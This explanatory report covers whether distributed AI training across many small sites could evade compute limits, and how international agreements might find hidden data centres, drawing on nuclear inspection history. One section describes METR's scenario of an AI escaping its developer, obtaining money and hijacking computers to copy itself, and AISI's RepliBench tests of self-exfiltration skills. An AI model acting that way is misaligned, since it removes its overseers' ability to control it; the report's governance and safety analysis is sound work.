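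## Could many small sites replace one large hidden data centre?

A site with 100,000 AI chips gives off too much heat and uses too much electricity to pass for an ordinary building. A developer could avoid this by dividing the chips among many small sites, but conventional training methods do not let chips so far apart train one model together. Newer methods do, though they become less efficient as the number of sites grows.

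### Why chips normally sit together

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer divides each batch of text among groups of chips, and each group calculates how the parameters should change to improve the model's predictions. The groups then average their results and update the model. No group can start the next batch until it has the others' results, so data centres connect their chips with links that carry 400 gigabits a second or more.

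Over the internet these exchanges would take far too long. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits a second. If the groups send and receive 32 bits for each parameter, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

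The full training run would need about 235,000 exchanges, or some 5,000 years.

Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer and smaller. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for dozens or hundreds of steps. The sites then pool their changes, and all continue from the combined version. They can also compress what they send, for example by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. One recent run exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, which together cut traffic about 4,400-fold.

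The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and an average of several diverging models is worse than one model trained in step. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, a run on *n* sites would need

1.5^(log₈ *n*)

times as much computation for the same result. That is about 2.5 times as much for 100 sites and 6 times for 10,000, though this is a rough extrapolation from small experiments.

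### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Sites at a time | Training operations | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10²² | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, average 17 | 4.8 × 10²³ | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 single chips in five data centres | 7 × 10²⁰ | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

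Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it trains on.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants took part over time, typically with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, and repeated this cycle. The 94.5 per cent in the table is the share of each cycle spent training, and doesn't account for the loss from copies of the model drifting apart.

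The finished model did slightly better than Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but worse on five of the other six tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much text. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the new model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026" (Clark, in *ImportAI 449*).

The connections were probably faster than the paper suggests. It assumes that each site downloads at no more than 500 megabits a second. By its own compression figures, a site had to fetch about 2 gigabytes from each of up to 19 others in every round, which would take ten minutes at that speed.

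Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B differently, splitting the model into 16 parts so that no chip had to hold all of it. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company stopped the run after two days because of the cost. By then the model had trained on about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The test shows that splitting a model this way works technically, but not that it can produce a good model. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections in July 2025. It made the claim in a press release disputing Covenant's record, when it was only starting a public retraining that outsiders could check.

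Large companies have tested the idea with a few big sites, with little loss of quality or speed. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent with conventional training. Nvidia says it trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site.

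Training over the internet is still far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 140 times as many as Covenant-72B. Marin, an open research project using donated compute, began a larger run in September 2026, but even that should take only about five times as many operations as Covenant-72B, based on the figures in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). However, the compute used in distributed runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that distributed training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts this will happen, because small companies and volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

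That doubt is less reassuring when a government or large company already has the chips. Such developers prefer large data centres because they are more efficient, but they would have a reason to accept the lower efficiency of small sites if inspectors were looking for large ones.

### What would it cost to stay under the limit?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published both the draft and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which examines whether a well-funded developer could break the ban using only sites too small to require registration. Rahman built a simulator from the results of published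 experiments, and assumed that each site had a 100-megabit connection and that the developer could train for two years.

| Operations | Threshold or model at that level | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
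| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as those at today's frontier. The table supports the first claim much better than the second. A small site has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is ideal, and the extra text helps less and less. Spending $3.8 billion instead of $31 million would buy only about three times as much useful computation. The more expensive run would match an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. Training methods have improved since then, so the model would probably be better than GPT-4, but frontier developers have those methods too.

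The two-year length of the run also matters. In six months the same machines would do only a quarter of the work, and the two-site network would not reach 10²⁴ operations. Rahman estimates that at today's pace of progress a run should last no more than about four and a half months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. A two-year run makes sense only if an agreement has already slowed progress for everyone.

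The results for small networks are more trustworthy than those for large ones. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. Two sites are well within that range and 34 are not far beyond Covenant's 20, but nobody has tried anything like 4,706. A network that large might also run out of text. By the paper's own formula it would need about 235 trillion tokens, although the paper speaks of tens of trillions. Meta used just over 30 trillion for Llama 4 Behemoth, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

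### The 16-chip rule and its memory limit

MIRI's draft applies to a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s if they are in one place, have fast links between them or "are networked to perform workloads together". The last condition already covers distributed training, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that enforcing it is difficult. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

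The original rule also counted only speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the limit and still hold a large model. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Owners would have to register any cluster that exceeded either limit.

Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. For a model of the same quality, the developer would need about five times as many sites. Rahman puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ operations, while MIRI writes in its post that the cost "nearly doubles". A developer with tens of millions of dollars could probably afford either increase, so the number of sites is the bigger deterrent.

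The memory limit would not stop the cheapest violation, though. Each site in Rahman's two-site example has 16 H100s with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so neither would have to register, and together they could still break the draft's ban within two years. MIRI's post says the change "closes the distributed training loophole", but Rahman's paper more accurately says it makes evasion expensive and complex, but not impossible.

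A lower limit would make evasion harder still, but more ordinary users would have to register. Rahman considers the burden minimal because research workstations and typical eight-chip servers are well below the limit. That is true of servers with H100s, but a newer server with eight B200s, like those in the Covenant run, has the computing power of about 20 H100s and would have to be registered even under the original rule. As chips get faster, a fixed limit will apply to machines with fewer and fewer chips.

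### More sites, more witnesses

Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 22 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite search to detect. Iranian investigators have found illegal bitcoin mines of about that size, but have probably missed most of them.

A developer with many such sites has to keep all of them secret. If each site has a probability *p* of being discovered, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that investigators find at least one of *n* sites is

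1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of being found. Investigators would then have a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one of two sites, 29 per cent for 34 sites, and 82 per cent for 170. With 4,706 sites they would be practically certain to find one. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and real sites would not be independent, because they share suppliers and staff, and a single informant in the purchasing department might know every address.

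Someone also has to install and repair the machines. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, one per 50,000 chip-hours, a 34-site network would have a failure about every four days and a 4,706-site network one every 40 minutes. Most failures do not need a visit, but technicians for the larger network would still have to travel between thousands of buildings. MIRI's post argues that nobody could keep such a workforce quiet, but it assumes tens of thousands of sites, and a network of 34 might need only a handful of trusted people. Whistleblowers are therefore a strong safeguard against the large networks needed for the best models, but a much weaker one against small networks that barely cross a threshold.

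Finding one site would not necessarily stop the training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version of the method in which the other groups of chips keep training if one drops out. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips and frequent failures, 16 independent groups spent 86 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 per cent for a single group that could drop its faulty chips. The same design would help a network survive a raid on one of its sites. Rahman suggests that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation, and notes that evidence at one site may lead to the others.

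Internet traffic is a poor clue to where these sites are. Rahman estimates that each site would need less than 40 megabits a second, while the average American connection uploads at 57 and downloads at 310, and most traffic is encrypted. Limiting connections to 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a government would have to impose that limit on ordinary households too, which Rahman rejects as an extreme measure.

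Chip purchases are easier to trace. Rahman rates both a chip register with location checks and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers. Against a state, no measure is rated above "medium", and whistleblowing is rated "low". These ratings are Rahman's judgement, not test results. A new register would miss chips that have already disappeared. The 34-site network needs the equivalent of 544 H100s, less than a thousandth of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers have brought into China. The 4,706-site network needs about 75,000, or 11 per cent of that estimate.

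A government might do better with a few medium-sized sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would draw 6 or 7 megawatts, making it too small for satellite searches to find reliably. The Google and Nvidia tests suggest that sites connected by fast links might lose little efficiency. Twenty sites would also need far fewer people than thousands of tiny ones. To rule this out, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster of 5,000 chips, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be very invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, governments could within a decade become unable to detect frontier training by its physical signs.

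### AI systems on unauthorised machines

An AI system might also spread across scattered machines without any person planning it. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a threat scenario in which a system escapes its developer's control, obtains money, rents or hijacks computers and runs more copies of itself. The copies could work separately, so they would not need even the occasional exchanges of data that a distributed training run requires.

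The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the skills an AI model would need to copy itself to other computers. The 86 tasks in its *RepliBench* benchmark cover obtaining resources, copying the model's parameters out of the developer's systems, installing them on other computers and keeping the copies running. In the first tests, none of five leading models posed a credible threat. They could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were strongest at obtaining compute and money and still weaker at installing copies and keeping them running, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

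AISI simplified the tests by examining each skill separately and, where possible, using simulated payment and cloud services. It argues that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but that one that can do them all might still fail in practice. AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Models have improved quickly since then, so these results are weak evidence of what the newest ones could do.

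Requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as the Biden administration proposed for foreign customers in 2024, would make it harder for an AI system to rent machines. The checks would not help against a system that broke into other people's computers instead.

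## How would an international agreement look for undeclared sites?

No international agreement limiting frontier AI is in force, so nobody has yet searched for an undeclared AI data centre under one. The United States and China have begun with a much smaller step, agreeing to hold talks on AI by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. In them, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They promise nothing about counting chips or inspecting data centres.

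On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not mention verification in its account of the speech. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An incident channel carries only what a government decides to report, so it would not expose a secret site.

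Methods of searching for undeclared sites exist only as proposals, which draw heavily on nuclear and chemical arms control. Inspectors would start with chip records and visit a suspected building only near the end.

### Declaring and counting existing chips

Each government would first report where its AI chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which data-centre operators list each chip and its location, and update the list whenever a chip changes hands. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart consider a registry highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up.

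The sample can be small if many chips are missing. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips but has secretly sent 500 of them elsewhere. Each chip on the inspectors' list then has a 95 per cent chance of being there, and the chance that 60 randomly chosen chips are all present is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

Inspectors who check 60 chips therefore have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that some are missing. If only 50 chips had gone, they would need to check almost 600 for the same chance. They would also have to make each chip prove its identity with its secret key, since labels allegedly fooled the officer in the Supermicro case.

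This only tests what a state has declared. To learn what it has left out, inspectors would have to compare the declarations with production and sales records:

undeclared chips = chips delivered − chips declared − chips exported or destroyed

Nuclear inspectors do a similar sum for uranium and plutonium. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and measures it to within 1 per cent, can lose track of 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for in one way, because they have serial numbers. With complete records, inspectors could list each missing chip and its last known buyer.

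Outside estimates are too imprecise to replace those records. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 20 million H100e, so an error of 1 per cent would be 200,000 H100e, enough for two hidden clusters of 100,000 each. Inspectors would need records from every manufacturer, including Chinese ones such as Huawei, and would have to check them against the output of the factories that make the chips.

A missing chip would not prove that a government was cheating. China may not know where all the smuggled Nvidia chips on its territory are, and their owners are unlikely to register them if they expect to lose them. An amnesty for people who declare such chips by a deadline would probably bring in more of them than a threat of prosecution. A country could also divert working chips by reporting them as broken. If it had a million declared chips and could write off 2 per cent of them every year without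 showing anyone the remains, it could divert 20,000 a year. The agreement would have to require owners to hand over broken chips or destroy them in front of inspectors.

A registry also needs a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in US export rules, which leave out most consumer hardware. They warn that developers might one day train large models on pooled gaming processors, though they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone collecting such processors in large numbers.

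### Why track chips before searching for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and looking for secret data centres, but they trust tracking much more, mainly because a developer could train a model on many linked clusters of about 5,000 chips each, and a state could probably hide clusters of that size. They think searching might work if the agreement only had to cover data centres with more than 50,000 chips.

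They also argue that a search for data centres would mostly find buildings that aren't used for AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that over 80 per cent of data-centre power went to non-AI work. That share has presumably fallen since, but inspectors would still visit many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. A state would have good reason to keep inspectors out of those sites, and inspectors could not tell such a refusal from an attempt to hide a violation.

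The strongest argument that monitoring could work is that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, by Scher and Thiergart's count. Monitors could follow every new chip from these factories to a declared data centre, where cameras and guards at the exits would make sure it stayed. Arms control offers a precedent. From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, to check what came out.

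Tracking new chips does little about the millions already sold. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that need a regularly renewed operating licence, similar to the one Congressman Foster plans to propose. Without renewals, a hidden site would soon stop working. But the lock has to be built into the chips first, and hardware locks have a poor security record. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security chip in 2020, despite the chip's high security certification.

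Engineers could add a lock to existing chips by enclosing each one in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But engineers would need physical access to the chips, so those in a hidden site would remain unlocked. To find existing chips, inspectors have to rely on declarations, old sales records and searches.

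### From a discrepancy to an inspection

North Korea's nuclear programme shows that inspectors can identify suspected undeclared sites and still be unable to enter them. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA analysed samples from its laboratory and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed what appeared to be two undeclared nuclear waste sites. In February 1993 the agency demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

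In an AI agreement, the discrepancy might be 5,000 missing chips whose last known buyer had also ordered several large chillers. Inspectors could then check satellite images and power records for that company's properties instead of for a whole country. The same evidence is much more informative in a narrower search. An image-recognition program with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings, far more than the number of real sites. If a sales record had narrowed the search to 100 buildings, one of which was the hidden site, the program would produce only 0.1 false alarms on average. A flagged building would then be the hidden site about 90 per cent of the time.

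#### Interviews

Inspectors could also interview people who might know about a secret project. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to design or make its chips. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the AI research it would restrict. On either estimate, a government could track where most of them work and notice if a group of experienced engineers dropped out of sight.

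Something like this happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already keep much of their research private. Tracking researchers' careers would also seriously invade the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong, a problem Scher and Thiergart acknowledge.

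An interview is only useful if the person can speak freely. The UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqi scientists without government observers and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. Before the invasion in March 2003, the inspectors held few private interviews and took nobody abroad. An AI agreement could copy the legal right quite easily, but scientists would still have to believe that their relatives would be safe.

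#### Whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, because they need no new technology. They suggest that employees report a narrow range of violations privately, to limit the risk of revealing trade secrets. How well such a programme works depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. If each insider independently had a one in a thousand chance of reporting the site in a given year, a project with 1,000 insiders would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 insiders would have a 5 per cent chance.

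Whistleblower protection would also have to suit the country. For an employee of an American company, a reward and a law against dismissal might be enough. Someone working on a secret state project risks prison or worse, and the state running the project also controls the border. That person would need a way to contact inspectors without the government's knowledge and a promise of asylum for their whole family.

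Informants can also be wrong or lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his claims in its case for war, and they turned out to be false. An agreement should treat an informant's report as a reason to look for other evidence or visit the site, not as proof of a violation.

#### Challenge inspections

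A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected, undeclared site that one party to an agreement may demand of another. Under Article XI of MIRI's draft agreement, a country that suspects a violation notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, the country can ask the agreement's Executive Council for help and request an inspection. The draft borrows this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortens the Convention's ten-day deadline for an explanation because AI develops quickly.

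Even five days may be too long for chips. By weight, 5,000 H100s and their servers would fill about five lorries, so a state asked about a building could empty it before the answer was due. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar weakness. Although it also lets a country demand an inspection without first asking for an explanation, the inspectors may not get inside the perimeter until 108 hours after they arrive in the country. They can watch the vehicles leaving while they wait, which would matter even more with chips.

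An emptied site would still contain evidence, because servers are much easier to move than transformers, chillers and a high-voltage connection. The utility's records would also show a large load that suddenly disappeared. Inspectors could ask what had used the electricity, but they could not prove how many AI chips had been there or what the chips had computed, and they would have to start searching for the chips again somewhere else.

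Countries may also hesitate to use the procedure. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. A false accusation is embarrassing, the accused country can demand an inspection in return, and a government may not want to reveal how it learned about a site. Every country also has reason to limit a procedure that rivals could use to look inside its military bases. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder.

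An agreement needs a body to decide whether an inspection is justified and what its results mean. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-country council vote to stop it. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft would initially consist of the United States and China, so if one accused the other, the accused would hold one of the two seats. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own intelligence-gathering, so neither would have to rely on the council's findings.

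Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could treat refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself. For ambiguous evidence, they list steps that start with a request for clarification and go on to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the suspect's computing clusters and partial penalties. MIRI's draft goes much further and would allow countries, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the hardware if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligent AI. A mistake would then be extremely serious, and the false reports about Iraq are a reason to require more than one kind of evidence.

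### How the main designs differ

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, two of which contain no method for finding hidden sites. Four of the others are the most detailed on the subject. They are the papers by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, MIRI's draft agreement, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to the comparison, all four include a chip registry, tracking of chip production, satellite images, protection for whistleblowers, interviews or human intelligence, and challenge inspections. They differ on the following methods:

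| Method | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of chip factories | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power consumption records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking and intercepted communications | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sensors for vibration and other physical signals | No | Yes | No | No |
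| Tracking where researchers work | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means that the proposal includes at least one measure of that kind. It doesn't show how much the proposal relies on it. Baker and colleagues, for example, treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six main "layers" of verification, each of which is meant to be able to verify a whole agreement on its own. Three of the layers are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

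For undeclared sites, the six layers provide less redundancy than they appear to, because nobody can attach a sensor to a cluster that hasn't been found. The technical layers could deal with hidden chips by preventing them from working without permission, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone would first have to track down the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with the help of people and satellites. Until every chip has a secure lock, finding hidden sites would depend mostly on the three layers that rely on people.

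The designs also differ in what they try to detect. Baker and colleagues look for thousands of chips running for months, so they can ignore smaller clusters. Because a violator could split a forbidden project evenly between a hidden data centre and a declared one, staying below the limit in both, they suggest applying half the limit to each. MIRI's draft, with its limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, requires a search for clusters about the size of two servers. It includes an appendix on ways of locating existing chips, and relies on member countries' intelligence and police agencies to find the clusters. Relying on these agencies could work well against private companies, but it gives much less assurance about a government that orders its own police not to look.

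### How much do several methods add?

The case for combining methods is simple arithmetic. Suppose inspectors use satellite images, power records, supply-chain records and informants, and each method has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular site. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Four mediocre methods would then make a fairly good system. The 30 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often any of these methods would find a site that a state was trying to hide.

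The independence of the detection methods matters as much as their individual success rates. A small site in an ordinary building has inconspicuous cooling, a modest electricity bill and few staff, so satellites, power records and informants may all miss it because of its size. Whistleblowing, interviews and much of human intelligence also require somebody who knows about the project and is willing to talk, so a small group of loyal staff would weaken all three, even though Baker and colleagues describe their detection layers as "largely independent".

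Suppose half of all hidden sites are so small and well staffed that none of the four methods can find them. Each method could still find 30 per cent of all sites, by finding 60 per cent of the other half. Together they would find

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 49%

A fifth method with the same success rate would raise the first figure from 76 to 83 per cent. If it had the same blind spot as the others, it would raise the second by less than one percentage point, because methods with that blind spot cannot find more than half of the sites, however many are used. A violator who knew about the blind spot would choose a site within it, and these methods would have no chance of finding that site.

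A new method is therefore most useful if it finds sites that other methods miss, even if it finds few sites overall. Matching serial numbers is a good candidate, because a missing chip leaves the same gap in the records whether it is in a warehouse or inside a mountain. But matching does not show where the chip is, and it fails if the factory's records are false or the chip disappeared before record-keeping began.

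More methods also mean more false alarms. If each of the four wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent buildings, independently of the others, and inspectors visit every building that any method flags, they will visit nearly 4 per cent of innocent buildings. Visiting only buildings that at least two methods flag would cut the false alarms to about 0.06 per cent, but it would also cut the chance of finding a hidden site from 76 to 35 per cent. An agreement that allowed only a few inspections a year might have to accept the lower chance.

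### What exposed secret nuclear sites?

Nuclear inspectors have looked for undeclared sites for decades, so their record is the best available test of these ideas. Three cases are especially relevant:

| | Start of work | What exposed it | Time until exposure | Condition when exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment programme | About 1982 | A defector and post-war inspections, 1991 | About nine years | Small-scale enrichment had begun before the war |
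| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | An Iranian opposition group, August 2002 | About two years | Under construction |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | Western intelligence, announced in September 2009 | At least three years | Under construction, no centrifuges installed |

American intelligence reportedly knew about both Iranian plants before they were exposed, so the time until exposure can be longer than the time until somebody found the site. The table also omits any programme that is still secret, so the three known cases cannot give an average time until exposure.

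#### Iraq and the rules that followed

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. The inspectors checked the material and buildings that Iraq had declared, while other buildings at the same centre housed part of the secret programme. The agency had the right to request special inspections elsewhere but had never used it to look for an undeclared site.

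After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, it had to accept far more intrusive inspections. It told the first inspection team that a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, made electrical transformers. Then a defector revealed that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that separate atoms with enormous magnets. In June, inspectors at a military site near Fallujah photographed lorries taking the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme the following month.

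In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency broader rights in countries that choose to accept it. Their governments have to declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. An AI agreement could similarly require declarations from chip factories and makers of specialised cooling equipment, and let inspectors visit undeclared buildings from the start.

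#### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's plants do not show how well the Additional Protocol works, because Iran did not apply it for most of the relevant period. Iran signed it in December 2003, after Natanz was exposed, and stopped applying it in February 2006, the year construction resumed at Fordow.

Natanz shows why it matters when a state must declare a site. Under the terms Iran had accepted at the time, it had to tell the IAEA about a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could build in secret for years without clearly breaking its reporting duty. If an AI agreement had a similar rule, such as requiring a declaration only when the chips arrive, a state could leave a site undeclared throughout construction, when a large data centre is easiest to recognise. It would be better to require a declaration before builders clear the land.

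In all three cases, people or intelligence agencies provided the decisive lead, rather than routine inspections of declared sites. This supports the AI proposals' emphasis on whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Tracking suppliers has also exposed a nuclear programme. In October 2003, Western agencies that had been following a Pakistani-led smuggling network intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its secret programme two months later.

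#### Why chips are different

Nuclear inspectors can find traces of material after it has been removed from a building. In 2003 they found particles of enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had extensively refurbished it. Chips emit no radiation and leave no comparable traces. After a state has moved its servers out, an inspector can show that a building had the power and cooling for a data centre, but not that it contained AI chips.

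Enriched uranium is also rare and tightly controlled, so an unexplained sample is suspicious in itself. Private companies legally own millions of AI chips, and an inspector who finds 500 of them in an office building may have found an ordinary start-up. The agreement therefore has to make undeclared possession unlawful for such a find to be evidence of a violation. The commercial market does help inspectors in one way, because manufacturers, shippers, insurers and banks keep records of chip sales, while a secret nuclear programme would try to avoid leaving such records.

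Inspectors could recognise the calutrons that Iraq tried to hide because their magnets weighed many tonnes and were carried on open lorries. Servers fit into closed lorries and look like any other computer equipment. They also work as soon as they are installed, whereas Iran took several years to build its centrifuges and learn to run them. A state that already owned the chips could set up a small cluster in an existing building much faster than Iran built Natanz, so inspectors cannot count on having two or three years to find it.

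## What could a hidden project achieve before it was found?

Western intelligence agencies and informants took years to expose Iran's secret enrichment plants, and they might take as long to find a hidden data centre. How much that delay matters depends on what the chips could do in the meantime. The easiest part of this to calculate is how long a given number of chips would take to train a model.

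### From chips to training time

If a training run achieves 40 per cent of the H100's full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the time it takes is

time = total operations ÷ (number of H100e × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

A site with 10,000 H100e would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. It would need four years to match the largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025, which took 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

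| Size of site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 289 days | 40 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 145 days | 289 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 29 days | 58 days |

Three of these columns match limits in proposed agreements collected by Koopmanschap and Barten. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would set the limit at 10²⁷. A hidden site with 10,000 H100e could exceed the lowest limit in about three days but would need eight years to exceed the highest. A strict limit therefore leaves inspectors almost no time to find a site of that size before it exceeds the limit.

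The largest training runs have probably grown since September 2025. If they kept growing fivefold a year, as they had since 2020, the record in September 2026 would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take 100,000 H100e two years. The record figure is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any real model.

In two years, roughly the time it took to expose Natanz, 10,000 H100e could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly four times as many as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The site would be far behind the frontier by then, but it could have produced a model that would have been at the frontier in 2025.

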